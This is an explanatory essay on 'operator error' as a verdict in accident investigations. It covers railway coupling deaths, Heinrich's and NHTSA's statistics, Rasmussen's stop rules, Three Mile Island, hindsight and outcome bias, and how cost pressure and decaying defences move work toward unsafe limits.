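# Operator error as an explanation of technological disasters

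## What "operator error" means and why critics say it blames the victim

Operator error is the verdict that an accident happened because of something the operator did or failed to do. The operator is the person directly controlling a system when it fails, such as a pilot, a train driver or a control-room technician. In some recent incidents the operator is an AI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks through software tools. Investigators and employers have reached this verdict in many industries since the early railways. Since the 1940s, a growing number of engineers and psychologists have objected to it because they think operators usually inherit dangerous situations that other people created. Some of them say the verdict blames the victim.

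### Coupling railway cars

Through the 1880s most American railway companies joined freight cars with a link and pin. A brakeman stood between two cars as they rolled together, guided an iron link into a socket and dropped a pin through it. Men who mistimed this lost fingers or hands, or were killed. McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, reports that people often judged a trainman's experience by the number of fingers he was missing. In 1893 coupling and uncoupling killed 310 trainmen and injured 8,753, out of about 180,000 employed.

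Managers blamed these casualties on the workers' own errors, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson says in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents*. The statistics of the time supported this view. Of the 460 employee deaths that McDonald tabulates for 1892, 271 come under "operating negligence", a label he distrusts because nobody then investigated accidents to a common standard. Inventors had meanwhile patented many alternatives to the link and pin. Managers kept the old device because it was simple and cheap, according to Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World*.

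In March 1893, Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, which required couplers that locked automatically and that a worker could release without going between the cars. The Act also stopped employers from arguing that an employee hurt by unlawful equipment had accepted the risk by staying in the job. Regulators gave the railways until August 1900 to comply. Coupling injuries fell from 5,055 in 1899 to 2,377 in 1901, even though the number of trainmen grew by 17 per cent. Deaths followed the deadline less closely. They dropped to 181 in 1894, years before it, and were back up to 272 in 1907, when far more men were at work. Per thousand trainmen, coupling deaths fell from 1.7 in 1893 to 0.7 in 1908, and injuries fell from 49 to 11, which is presumably too large a drop to be explained by trainmen taking more care.

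(Leveson's account puts the number killed while coupling at about 16,000 in seven years. That is far too high, since McDonald's worst year has 310. It is nearer to the number of railway workers who died from all causes over such a period.)

### Slips, mistakes, violations and latent conditions

Psychologists sort the things operators do wrong by what the person intended. A slip is an action other than the one the person meant to take, as when a driver reaches for the brake but presses the accelerator. In a mistake, the action goes to plan but the plan is wrong, as when a driver overtakes after wrongly judging that there is time. A violation is deliberately breaking a rule, usually without wishing to cause harm, such as speeding to finish a delivery round on time.

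The psychologist James Reason added a distinction based on when the harm appears. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) defines an active failure as an error or violation with an immediate bad effect, generally committed by people at the front line. A latent condition, which Reason then called a latent failure, is a weakness that earlier design, management or regulatory decisions have left in the system. It may do no harm for years, until something sets it off. When the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, the active failure was leaving harbour with the bow doors open. The latent conditions included a crew too small for its work and strong pressure from management to keep to the docking schedule at Dover.

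The idea that bad design produces errors dates back at least to 1947, when Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, two psychologists working for the American air forces, reported on 460 "pilot error" experiences in operating aircraft controls (the quotation marks are theirs). In a typical case, a pilot who meant to move the flaps moved the landing gear instead, in a cockpit where the two levers looked alike and were close together. Fitts and Jones traced such errors to the shape and placement of the controls, which a designer could change, whereas a supervisor might have blamed the pilot's inattention. Dekker, in *Accidents Are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist* (2003), counts their work as the root of what safety researchers call the "new view", which treats an error as something to be explained rather than as an explanation. Because Fitts and Jones relied on experiences that pilots recalled,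 they could show which confusions a cockpit made likely, but not what share of all crashes those confusions caused.

### The figures that made operators look like the main cause

The oldest well-known figure comes from Herbert W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he published a study attributing 88 per cent of industrial accidents to the unsafe acts of persons and 10 per cent to unsafe mechanical or physical conditions. He judged the remaining 2 per cent unpreventable. He drew on 12,000 closed insurance claims and 63,000 cases from the records of plant owners. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) points out that he assigned each accident one cause, either personal or mechanical, and never both. If a worker reached into a machine that had no guard, the accident would count once, under whichever heading the classifier preferred. Heinrich also advised investigators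 to stop at "the first proximate and most easily prevented cause". This is an unusually explicit stop rule, the criterion by which an investigator stops looking for further causes.

When officials in Pennsylvania counted 91,773 injury cases in 1953, they could record both an unsafe act and a hazardous condition for the same case. They recorded a hazardous condition in 92 per cent of the non-fatal injuries and an unsafe act in 93 per cent. The two were almost equally common, without the large gap in Heinrich's ratio.

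Nobody can recheck Heinrich's work, because researchers have looked for his files without success. Manuele prefers a rule associated with the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming, which attributes 85 per cent of problems to the system and 15 per cent to the worker. Manuele draws a similar conclusion from more than 1,700 incident reports he has read, but he judges that about 80 per cent of them had inadequate information about causes, so the reversed ratio is hardly better founded than the original. Heinrich's views were less one-sided than his ratio suggests, since he wrote that the initiative and the main burden of accident prevention lay with the employer. Busch (2019), in *Heinrich’s Local Rationality*, finds that recent critics have attributed claims to Heinrich without substantiating them.

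A vaguer figure, 70 to 80 per cent, comes up in writing about industrial accidents generally. Rasmussen (1999), a Danish engineer and one of the founders of modern accident research, wrote that analysts had often found human error to be a determining factor in that share of cases. He named no study as the source of the figure and did not endorse it. He added that analysts normally find several errors and faults in the same accident, then typically choose an error by the pilot, process operator or train driver as the "root cause". Because the range only counts analysts' conclusions, it cannot show that those conclusions were right.

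"Human error" is a much wider category than operator error. In data that Reason discusses, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, identified 387 root causes of 180 significant events from 1983 and 1984. Human performance problems made up 52 per cent of the causes. The largest group of these problems, at 43 per cent, was deficient procedures or documentation, which someone away from the controls had written. Reason estimated that operators initiated only about 8 per cent of all the root causes. This equals the share for "failure to follow procedures", so his estimate probably leaves out operators who erred through lack of knowledge or training. Including them would give a higher figure, but still one far below 70 per cent.

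The most quoted figure today is that human error causes 94 per cent of serious road crashes. It comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015), a short memo from the American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Between 2005 and 2007, NHTSA researchers investigated a sample of 5,470 crashes at the scene. They normally gave each crash a single "critical reason", which the memo defines as the immediate reason for the event that led to the impact, and often the last failure in the chain. They assigned it to drivers in 94 per cent of crashes, for things like inattention, misjudged gaps and falling asleep, and to vehicles and the environment in about 2 per cent each. The researchers looked at the vehicles mainly from the outside, so they could easily miss a hidden fault in the brakes or steering.

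The memo warns that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". State transport agencies and the federal Department of Transportation ignored this warning and presented the 94 per cent figure as the share of serious crashes "due to human error", often while promoting automated vehicles, as Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading* reports. In Maine, a resident cited it to state legislators to argue against vehicle inspections. In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, called the continued use of the statistic dangerous because it relieved everyone except drivers of responsibility. NHTSA promised to change the wording on its website. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues,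 2025) still reports that NHTSA attributes 94 per cent of crashes to driver error, although it also warns that the label "human error" hides underlying causes.

Suppose a driver takes a bend too fast on a wet night and leaves the road. The tyres are worn, the warning sign has fallen down, and the driver is fourteen hours into a shift. If any one of these things had been different, the car might have stayed on the road, so each can fairly be called a cause. A researcher who may record only one critical reason will probably choose the driver's speed, because it came last. But coming last doesn't show that it contributed most or would have been easiest to correct beforehand. Choosing the last event also tends to single out operators, whatever others got wrong. *Nuclear Engineering International* describes the operator as the end of a chain in which a manager decides what to do, a designer decides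 how, and the operator then has to do it. The driver's decision to speed is still a cause of the crash, but the 94 per cent figure doesn't justify treating such errors as the only or main cause.

### Blaming the victim

The phrase "blaming the victim" comes from an argument about poverty. The American psychologist William Ryan published *Blaming the Victim* in 1971, partly in answer to a 1965 government report in which Daniel Patrick Moynihan traced much of the poverty of Black Americans to their family structure. Ryan complained that well-meaning people study those who suffer from a social problem, find some way they differ from everyone else, and then treat that difference as the cause. In one of his examples, health campaigns against lead poisoning urged mothers to stop small children from eating paint flakes, while landlords kept breaking the laws against leaving lead paint on the walls.

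Employers were blaming victims long before Ryan named the habit, as when a manager called a brakeman with a crushed hand careless. The idea of the "accident-prone" worker is another example. Psychologists spent decades trying to identify this type. Reason recalls that some people did have more accidents than others, but they were not the same people from one period to the next, and nobody found a clear accident-prone personality.

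In workplace safety, the dispute has centred on Heinrich's legacy, especially on programmes that try to prevent injuries by watching workers and correcting their habits. Trade unionists have been prominent among the critics. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* lists James Howe, a former safety official of the United Auto Workers, among those who dispute Heinrich's theories. Thomas Krause, a leading promoter of behaviour-based programmes, wrote in 1990 that perhaps 80 to 90 per cent of incidents had behavioural causes. But by 2005, in a passage that Manuele quotes, he thought that dividing causes into behaviour and equipment was not useful and could do harm.

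The word "victim" fits the brakeman, who was the one hurt, better than it fits a ship's officer whose passengers drown. The passengers' families may well resent it. Dekker avoids some of this difficulty by describing people who err as the recipients of failures that began "higher up and farther away". He adds that this does not justify shifting the blame further up the organisation.

The charge contains three claims, which need separate testing because any of them could hold without the others.

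Critics say a verdict of operator error is incomplete because it omits conditions without which the error would not have happened or would have done no damage. Whether it does is a question of fact. James Reason argues that an accident in a well-protected system requires several contributing factors at once, each necessary and none sufficient. If he is right, a verdict that names only the operator will nearly always leave something out.

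Whether it is unfair to blame an operator depends on what the operator knew and could have done. The case for unfairness is strongest when the operator had little control over the system, or broke a rule that people had already stopped following in everyday work. Rules lapse this way through what Rasmussen called migration to the boundary, in which cost and workload pressures gradually move work toward the limit of safe operation. Blaming the operator can still be fair when it doesn't fully explain the accident. A drunk driver who crashes on a badly lit road is at fault, even though the road also needs better lighting.

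Critics also object that a verdict of operator error leaves the hazard in place for the next person. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes how those who see erratic people as the problem tend to call for removal, retraining, more effort and stricter procedures. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* similarly complained that when investigations stop too soon, managers typically "fix the technical problem and replace or retrain the individual responsible" and believe the matter closed. Railway managers who blamed careless brakemen had little reason to buy new couplers. But investigators can fault an operator and still call for changes to the equipment. In March 2026 the NTSB (2026) concluded that drivers' overreliance on Ford's hands-free driving system contributed to two fatal crashes, and it recommended standard performance requirements and closer oversight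 of the technology.

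## How an investigation comes to stop at the operator

Every cause of an accident has earlier causes, so an investigator has to decide where to stop looking. Heinrich gave his investigators a written instruction for this, but most investigators have none. Rasmussen's 1990 paper *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* describes the unwritten rules they follow instead, and why those rules so often lead them to stop at the operator.

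### Tracing an accident backwards

Investigators start from the damage and work back. Suppose a tank at a chemical works overflows one night because an inlet valve stayed open. The valve stayed open because the technician who had opened it left to deal with an alarm in another building and forgot to close it. The technician was alone because, eighteen months earlier, a manager had cut the night shift from two people to one. The manager was trying to meet a budget set by the directors, who had reasons for setting it.

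According to Rasmussen, the search ends when investigators run out of information, reach an abnormal event so familiar that it seems to need no explanation, or find a problem they know how to fix. In this example, all three favour stopping at the technician.

Investigators tend to run out of information when they reach a person, because the causes of someone's actions are hard to trace. A metallurgist can cut open a failed valve and see how a crack grew, but a technician who forgot about an open valve may not know why, and after an air crash the pilots are often dead. Investigators also run short of money and staff. The safety researchers Johnson and Holloway point out in *‘Systemic Failures’ and ‘Human Error’ in Canadian TSB Aviation Reports* that most accident agencies have a small core staff and struggle to find specialists in fields such as software forensics. Later information can change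 a verdict, as it did after Chernobyl, when international experts who had mainly blamed the operators came to put more weight on the reactor's design.

Everyone has forgotten something like a valve, so an investigator who finds that an operator forgot one feels that the accident now makes sense. Rasmussen noticed that analysts similarly accept a failed component as the cause if components of that type fail now and then. But they keep looking if the designer should have chosen a better part, or if a more alert or better-trained operator could have stopped the trouble from spreading. In the second case, they end up with an operator error even though a machine broke first.

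A remedy for an individual's error is nearly always available. A supervisor can retrain the technician or put up a notice about valves by the end of the week. Hospitals seem to prefer remedies like these. *Investigators are human too*, a study of patient safety investigations, cites reviews in which the overwhelming majority of recommendations after serious incidents counted as "weak". Most often they aimed to change how individuals behave, through reminders, rewritten policies and more training, rather than things like the design of equipment.

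The decision to cut the night shift is harder to reach, even for investigators with plenty of time. They look for what was unusual, and the cut was a normal event. The manager had a budget to meet, and for eighteen months nothing overflowed. The cut is also outside the main sequence of events. Rasmussen pictured an accident as a path of changes, here running from the open valve to the spill, with side branches for the conditions already in place. The technician acted on the main path, while the staffing cut is on a side branch, as latent conditions generally are. It made forgetting more dangerous because there was no second person to notice the valve, but it didn't trigger any of that night's events. Investigators who keep asking what happened just before can therefore follow the main path to its end without examining the cut.

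### How the purpose changes the stopping point

Where investigators should stop depends on what they want to know. If they only want to explain the accident, they can stop at a familiar abnormal event.

Investigators who want to allocate responsibility look for someone who made an error while having what Rasmussen calls "power of control" over their own acts. Lawyers have traditionally made exceptions only for cases such as physical force or an epileptic fit. Rasmussen thought these exceptions too narrow, because operators who face an unfamiliar emergency fall back on habits from normal work, which planners and managers shape. The manager at the chemical works had time to think about the night shift, whereas the technician had two urgent jobs at once. The manager had more control in any ordinary sense of the word, but the usual way of tracing causes draws attention to the technician.

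Investigators who want to prevent the next accident need a different rule, which is to stop where somebody could act differently in future and where the change would work. That might be at any link in the chain, including links where nothing went wrong. An automatic cut-off on the inlet would have prevented the overflow, but its absence doesn't show up in a list of the night's errors, because the tank had never had one. Rasmussen therefore wanted analysts to include normal activities in their accounts of accidents, as well as deviations.

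In practice investigators often serve several purposes at once. Under Canadian law, it is not the function of the Transportation Safety Board (TSB) to assign fault, but the board must not withhold findings merely because readers might infer fault from them. American law goes further and bars anyone from using the Chemical Safety Board's conclusions in a lawsuit arising from the accident. The American NTSB has relied on manufacturers and operators for help with its technical work. A review by the RAND research institute, quoted in *Sources of Failure* (Johnson, 2003), warned that these companies are also the most likely defendants when victims sue. Such a company has an obvious interest in where the investigation ends. Johnson and Holloway also quote Ayeko, an experienced investigator, who believes that investigators looking for "cause" rather than "information about cause" often drift towards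 whatever is easiest to connect with blame.

### Three Mile Island

An investigation of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania could plausibly stop at several points. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of the station's second reactor stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened, as designed, to reduce it. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for two hours and twenty-two minutes.

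A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. The light showed only whether the electrical signal to open the valve was on. No instrument showed the valve's position directly. A high temperature in the pipe beyond the valve could have warned the operators, but a valve had been leaking into that pipe for some time, and they had become used to high readings.

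About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and forced roughly 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the system. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the system's pressure. Their training had taught them never to let this tank fill completely, and they concluded that the reactor had too much water. Within a few minutes they shut off one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. But the reactor was running short of water. Water was boiling elsewhere in the system, and the steam was pushing up the level in the pressuriser. The core overheated and about half of it melted.

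A very similar accident had happened eighteen months earlier, in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse station in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also saw the level rise and cut back the emergency cooling. They were lucky, because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and they found the open valve after about twenty minutes. Two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, Joseph Kelly and Bert Dunn, recognized the danger. In February 1978 Dunn warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power might well uncover the core, and asked the company to give operators clearer instructions about when they could reduce the emergency flow. Staff who dealt with customers wondered whether the new instructions would cause other problems. They passed the question to another department, which had not settled it by March 1979,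 so the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

An investigator who had the control-room records but not the manufacturer's files would run out of information on reaching the operators. The records show when the operators cut back the pumps, but not what someone at another company might have told them beforehand. An investigator looking for a familiar abnormal event might stop at the stuck valve, since relief valves do stick. But the operators could have compensated for the stuck valve by leaving the pumps alone, so an investigator with the habit Rasmussen described would probably move on to the operators and stop there.

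The search for a responsible person is less predictable. Under traditional ideas of control, the operators are responsible because nobody forced them to touch the pumps. The plant's owner, General Public Utilities, instead sued the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, for failing to pass on the lesson of Davis-Besse, and Babcock & Wilcox blamed the operators. Someone looking for a cure would find several things to fix, including the misleading light, the training about the pressuriser and the lack of any reliable way to spread lessons between plants. After the accident, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to install a direct indication of whether their relief valves were open.

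President Carter appointed a commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), concluded that inappropriate operator action was the major factor in turning a small incident into a serious accident, and that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the emergency cooling had stayed on. The commissioners then asked why the operators had acted as they did. They found poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents, and they held the utility, its suppliers and the regulator responsible. Given such deficiencies, they wrote, an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable", whether or not operator error "explains" this particular case.

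One near miss and one accident are not enough to establish that such an accident was "inevitable". But at Davis-Besse, a different crew, trained for the same type of reactor, made the same misjudgement in the same situation. That makes it hard to believe that the crew at Three Mile Island were unusually careless. It also means that replacing them would have done little to make other plants with similar reactors safer.

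### Knowing how the story ended

The operators didn't know the valve was open when they cut back the cooling. Investigators always know this, which makes the decision hard for them to understand and leaves them liable to hindsight bias. They are also liable to outcome bias, the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its outcome.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) is a reprint. He gave students in Israel a description of about 150 words of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. He listed four possible outcomes and asked how probable each had been, given the description. One group received only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating what had "actually" happened. Each of these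 four groups read a different outcome, so three of them had false information.

Students who were not told the outcome gave the British a 33.8 per cent chance of victory on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2 per cent. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave them a 38.4 per cent chance, compared with 21.3 per cent among those not told the outcome. Fischhoff ran 24 comparisons of this kind, using four events. In all of them, the outcome seemed more probable to people who had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

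In a second experiment, he asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. An investigator does something close to this last task when deciding what an operator should have foreseen.

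Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. The description mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, against 4.11 for those who thought the Gurkhas had won. An investigator makes the same sort of judgement when choosing which events belong in the causal chain, and may see a chain in events that did not look like one beforehand.

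Fischhoff acknowledged that an outcome can be evidence of how likely it was. If the Gurkhas had won two of four identical wars and then won the fifth, it would be reasonable to raise their chances. But this can't justify his students' answers in general, because their estimates rose just as reliably for false outcomes as for true ones.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an index of replications, lists one successful replication and two failed ones. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a medium-sized effect (0.60 standard deviations). *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, although pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other failed replication, from 2024, also looked at depressive symptoms and reported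 its result in almost the same words, so the two may not be independent.

A newer experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, did find the effect. People gave the actual outcome an average probability of 60.7 per cent when asked to judge with hindsight and 49.5 per cent when asked to judge as if they did not know it. But those who had answered with hindsight first lowered their estimates by nearly 10 points when asked to set the outcome aside, which Fischhoff's students could hardly do. Hindsight bias is probably real, but its size varies and people may be able to correct for some of it.

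The evidence for outcome bias is more consistent, and much of it comes from professionals judging work like their own. In the 1980s American anaesthetists began studying malpractice claims to find out what was going wrong in their field. They relied on reviewers to judge whether the care had been adequate and, according to APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, became concerned that the reviewers might be biased. For *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which a patient had suffered a temporary or permanent injury. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They then divided the original and altered cases at random into two sets and asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care.

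The two versions of the story described the same actions by the anaesthetist, but the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the proportion of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28 points.

Later studies found the same bias. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* reports on 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners in Rotterdam, who gave marks out of ten for trainees' reasoning in six ambiguous cases. The versions of each case differed only in the last sentence, which gave the outcome. The average mark was 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly, close to a fail, since marks up to 5 counted as insufficient. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight,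 and implicit*, 191 doctors, mostly emergency physicians, rated the care in four cases. A bad outcome lowered their ratings in three of them. The exception was a case written to show excellent care, so outcomes may matter most when the right decision is debatable. Lay people show the bias too. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* replicated the finding of a 1988 experiment, in which people rated the decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients more highly if the patient lived.

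Outcome bias gives investigators another reason to stop at the operator. A debatable decision looks like a clear error once it ends in disaster, and a clear error is the kind of abnormal event that seems to complete an explanation. But none of these experiments followed a full accident investigation. People who spend months on one case may argue each other out of a first impression, or they may become more attached to it.

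### What official reports actually name

If these pressures were as strong as they sound, official reports should name individuals more often than anything else. Johnson and Holloway tested this by counting every cause and contributing factor in major aviation reports from the NTSB and the TSB. Each sorted them into categories independently. *A Longitudinal Analysis of the Causal Factors in Major Maritime Accidents* gives the combined results.

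| Share of causes and contributing factors | United States (26 reports) | Canada (27 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual error | 37% | 50% |
| Organisations, including regulators | 48% | 22% |
| Equipment | 12% | 20% |
| Other | 3% | 8% |

The American investigators named organisations more often than individuals, while the Canadians did the reverse. Johnson and Holloway attribute the difference mainly to the accidents themselves. The Canadian reports include far more private pilots in small aircraft, who do most things themselves, without a large company to support them. The results for 22 American shipping accidents were even further from the stereotype, with organisations at 53 per cent and individual error at 27 per cent.

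In its Canadian aviation reports, the TSB lists causes and contributing factors together without saying which is which, so Johnson and Holloway had to separate them by their own judgement. One of them classified 56 per cent of the causes as human error, and the other 75 per cent. Human error made up only 22 and 28 per cent of the contributing factors. Company management accounted for about 1 per cent of the causes but 27 per cent of the contributing factors. The ranking of pilots above managers therefore came from two specialists in system failures, not from the TSB. They used no formal method, and they acknowledge that the figures reflect their own judgements as well as the board's. They seem to have felt the same pull towards the operator that Rasmussen described.

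The counts also depend on how finely a report divides its findings. Both researchers found five human errors in one Canadian crash, where the crew descended in cloud far below the safe altitude and kept going despite a warning from the aircraft's systems. That accident produced about half of the human-error causes for 1999. These agencies also investigate only a small and serious fraction of what people report to them. Canada's board received reports of 1,812 aviation accidents in 2002. An employer looking into a crushed hand has less money, independence and expertise than these agencies, and the hospital recommendations suggest that such inquiries still concentrate on individuals. At least for major American accidents, however, official investigators do not habitually stop at the operator.

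### Why stop at the manager?

Defenders of the older approach can reasonably reply that if stopping at the operator is arbitrary, so is stopping at the manager. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) favour looking beyond the operator, but they open *Behind Human Error* with a parable that makes this point. An operator enters the wrong number and a machine blows up. Some "enlightened people" explain that the real failures belong to managers and designers. The managers and designers protest that they had deadlines and budgets, didn't know what the consequences would be, and are being judged in hindsight, and the enlightened people don't know what to say.

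Managers can in turn pass the blame on. Johnson and Holloway extend the argument to the regulators who set the conditions for an industry, and then to the politicians who limit what regulators can do. They also doubt that senior managers can reasonably be expected to know the details of everyday work, especially when junior managers find it hard to pass bad news upwards.

Rasmussen argued that because stop rules are vague and usually unstated, analysts tend to find the kinds of causes their profession is discussing at the time. They had focused first on technical faults and then on human errors, and he expected them to move on to designers and managers. Reason was already doing so in the same journal issue, where he wrote that front-line operators are rarely the main instigators of a breakdown. Johnson and Holloway's preliminary counts from NTSB reports partly support this prediction. Between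 1976–1984 and 1996–2004, the share of operator errors fell and the share of organisational causes rose, but operator errors then seem to have increased again in 2004–2006. In the Canadian reports, they found no trend away from human error between 1996 and 2002.

A shift like this could mean that investigators have got better at finding causes or that they have changed their habits, and the counts can't be used to distinguish the two. Investigators who look at managers are as prone to hindsight bias as those who look at operators. *Sources of Failure* describes a fire on the Australian research ship *Aurora Australis*, which started when a fuel line split and diesel reached hot turbochargers. The crew had fitted flexible hoses without the required approval, and knowledge of some of them was lost as engineers left. The hoses were part of a long effort to deal with fuel pipes that kept failing,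 but an investigator could easily take them as a sign that the company didn't care about safety. Johnson thinks many investigators reason backwards from a severe accident to a rotten culture.

Blaming the accident at Three Mile Island on the person who left the Babcock & Wilcox memo unanswered would repeat the operator-error explanation, with an office worker in place of a control-room operator. In a passage that Fischhoff quotes, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter wrote about the missed warnings before Pearl Harbor that "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." The memo, too, stands out now because of what happened next.

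So the objection succeeds against anyone who wants to blame a manager instead of the operator. It does much less to support a verdict of operator error, because even if every stopping point is a choice, that is no reason to choose the operator. Some choices are also better than others once the purpose is clear. Someone who wants to allocate blame has to ask the same questions about a manager as about an operator, while someone who wants to prevent accidents can ask whether a change at a given point would work, how many other accidents it would prevent and what it would cost. A clear instruction about the emergency pumps would have cost Babcock & Wilcox very little and reached every plant with the same type of reactor.

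Looking further up the chain of causes is not always better by this test. In 1999 Railtrack, the company that ran Britain's railway tracks, estimated that a system to supervise trains continuously and slow them when drivers missed a signal would cost about $2 billion, and that a more limited system, which acted only near key signals, would cost about $310 million. A regulator could not choose between them by deciding who was to blame for trains passing red lights.

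Rasmussen proposed studying the ordinary decisions that had combined to make the accident possible, instead of looking for one decisive error at any level. Later methods based on this idea, such as his AcciMap and Leveson's CAST, trace an accident through companies and regulators as well as operators. The analyst still decides where to stop, but other people can more easily see and dispute that decision.

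## How ordinary pressure moves work past the safe limit

The manager who cut the night shift at the chemical works made an ordinary decision. Companies make many like it every year, usually because money is short and people are busy. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explained how such decisions together move work toward the limit of safe operation, a process called migration to the boundary. *Advancing a sociotechnical systems approach to workplace safety*, a 2015 paper, counts this idea among his main contributions because most engineers think of the systems they build as static.

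### Three boundaries and two pressures

Rasmussen pictured the possible ways of doing a job as points in a space with three edges. One edge is economic failure, where the chemical works costs too much to run and closes. Another is unacceptable workload, where the technicians have more to do than they can manage. The third is the limit of safe performance, beyond which people may lose control of the process and the tank may overflow.

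Managers ask for the same output at lower cost to avoid economic failure, and workers find easier ways to do each task to avoid overload. Rasmussen called these pressures the cost gradient and the effort gradient. Neither group intends to make the work more dangerous, but together the pressures move it toward the safe limit, where no equally steady pressure pushes back.

People also vary how they work from day to day, because a tool is missing or a colleague is ill. Rasmussen compared these variations to the "Brownian movements" of molecules in a gas. The variations let people discover shortcuts. A technician who skips a check on a hectic night may find that the job takes ten minutes less and nothing goes wrong, and then skip the check on quiet nights too.

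A slight bias toward shortcuts is hard to notice at first. Suppose random variation moves the work one unit in either direction in a typical week, while the bias moves it a tenth of a unit toward the limit. After a month, the random changes still have a much larger effect than the bias. After five years, the bias has moved the work 26 units, while the random changes, which partly cancel out, have typically moved it about 16.

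Rasmussen thought safety campaigns could preserve a margin, but only while they continued, because the pressures they oppose don't stop. He was also wary of widening the margin with better equipment, since people adapt to that as well. A driver with anti-lock brakes may follow the next car more closely, and if that leaves less room to recover from a skid, the new brakes could make the road more dangerous. Rasmussen preferred to make the limit visible and give people a chance to practise near it. At the chemical works, this might mean putting a level gauge beside the inlet valve and running drills with a tank that is filling too fast.

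Without such help, people have to guess where the limit is. Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, added a line to the diagram called the marginal boundary. This is the limit an organisation observes in practice, and it normally lies some way inside the true one. People cross it now and then, and usually nothing bad happens. The line then gradually moves outwards, until they regularly work in conditions they would once have treated as an emergency. A painful and well-publicised accident tends to move it back in a single step.

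Their main example is a large American hospital where the beds had been full for several weeks. Near the end of a routine operation, a nurse learned that the recovery room had no space for the patient. Someone there was waiting for an intensive care bed. The patient in that bed was well enough to move to a ward, but the ward bed was still occupied by a man waiting for a relative to drive him home. Staff coped by matching each operation to a discharge they expected later the same day. In another case, doctors anaesthetised a patient before an intensive care bed was free, because they had become used to one becoming available in time. None did, and they had to cancel the operation.

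The doctors in that case were trying to keep operations going, which is their job. Running a hospital so full can also be profitable, because it spreads fixed costs over more patients.

### How defence in depth hides the limit

Hazardous industries rely on defence in depth, meaning several protective layers that must all fail before an accident happens. This is a sensible protection against a single mistake, but Rasmussen pointed out that breaking one defence has no visible effect because the others still hold. He expected the defences to decay together over time wherever pressure to cut costs dominated.

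Suppose a tank has four defences against overflowing: a technician who watches the level, a colleague who checks, an alarm and an automatic cut-off. Each fails 1 in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, so that one doesn't make another more likely, the chance that all four fail together when needed is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 100 million.

If each defence decays until it fails 1 time in 5, all four fail together on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 of demands, or 16 in 10,000, which is 160,000 times the earlier risk. At least one defence fails on 59 per cent of demands, yet 99.84 per cent of demands still end without an overflow. Anyone who waits for harm before suspecting trouble therefore gets no local warning. An inspector who tested the alarm a hundred times would easily notice the decay, but tests cost money and produce nothing to sell, so they may be among the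 first things cut.

The same figures show why people can't judge their own safety margin in isolation. A maintenance worker who lets the alarm decay while the other three defences are sound raises the chance of an overflow from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 5 million. If the other three have already decayed, the same neglect raises it from 1 in 12,500 to 1 in 625. The worker does the same thing in both cases and can't tell from the alarm which case it is.

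Real defences are rarely independent, and four that always fail together are no better than one. Suppose that each again fails 1 time in 100, but that a tenth of those failures come from something that disables all four at once, such as a flood in the control building. All four will then fail together about once in 1,000 demands, 100,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. If each defence decays until it fails 1 time in 5, and a tenth of those failures still have a shared cause, all four will fail together about once in 50 demands.

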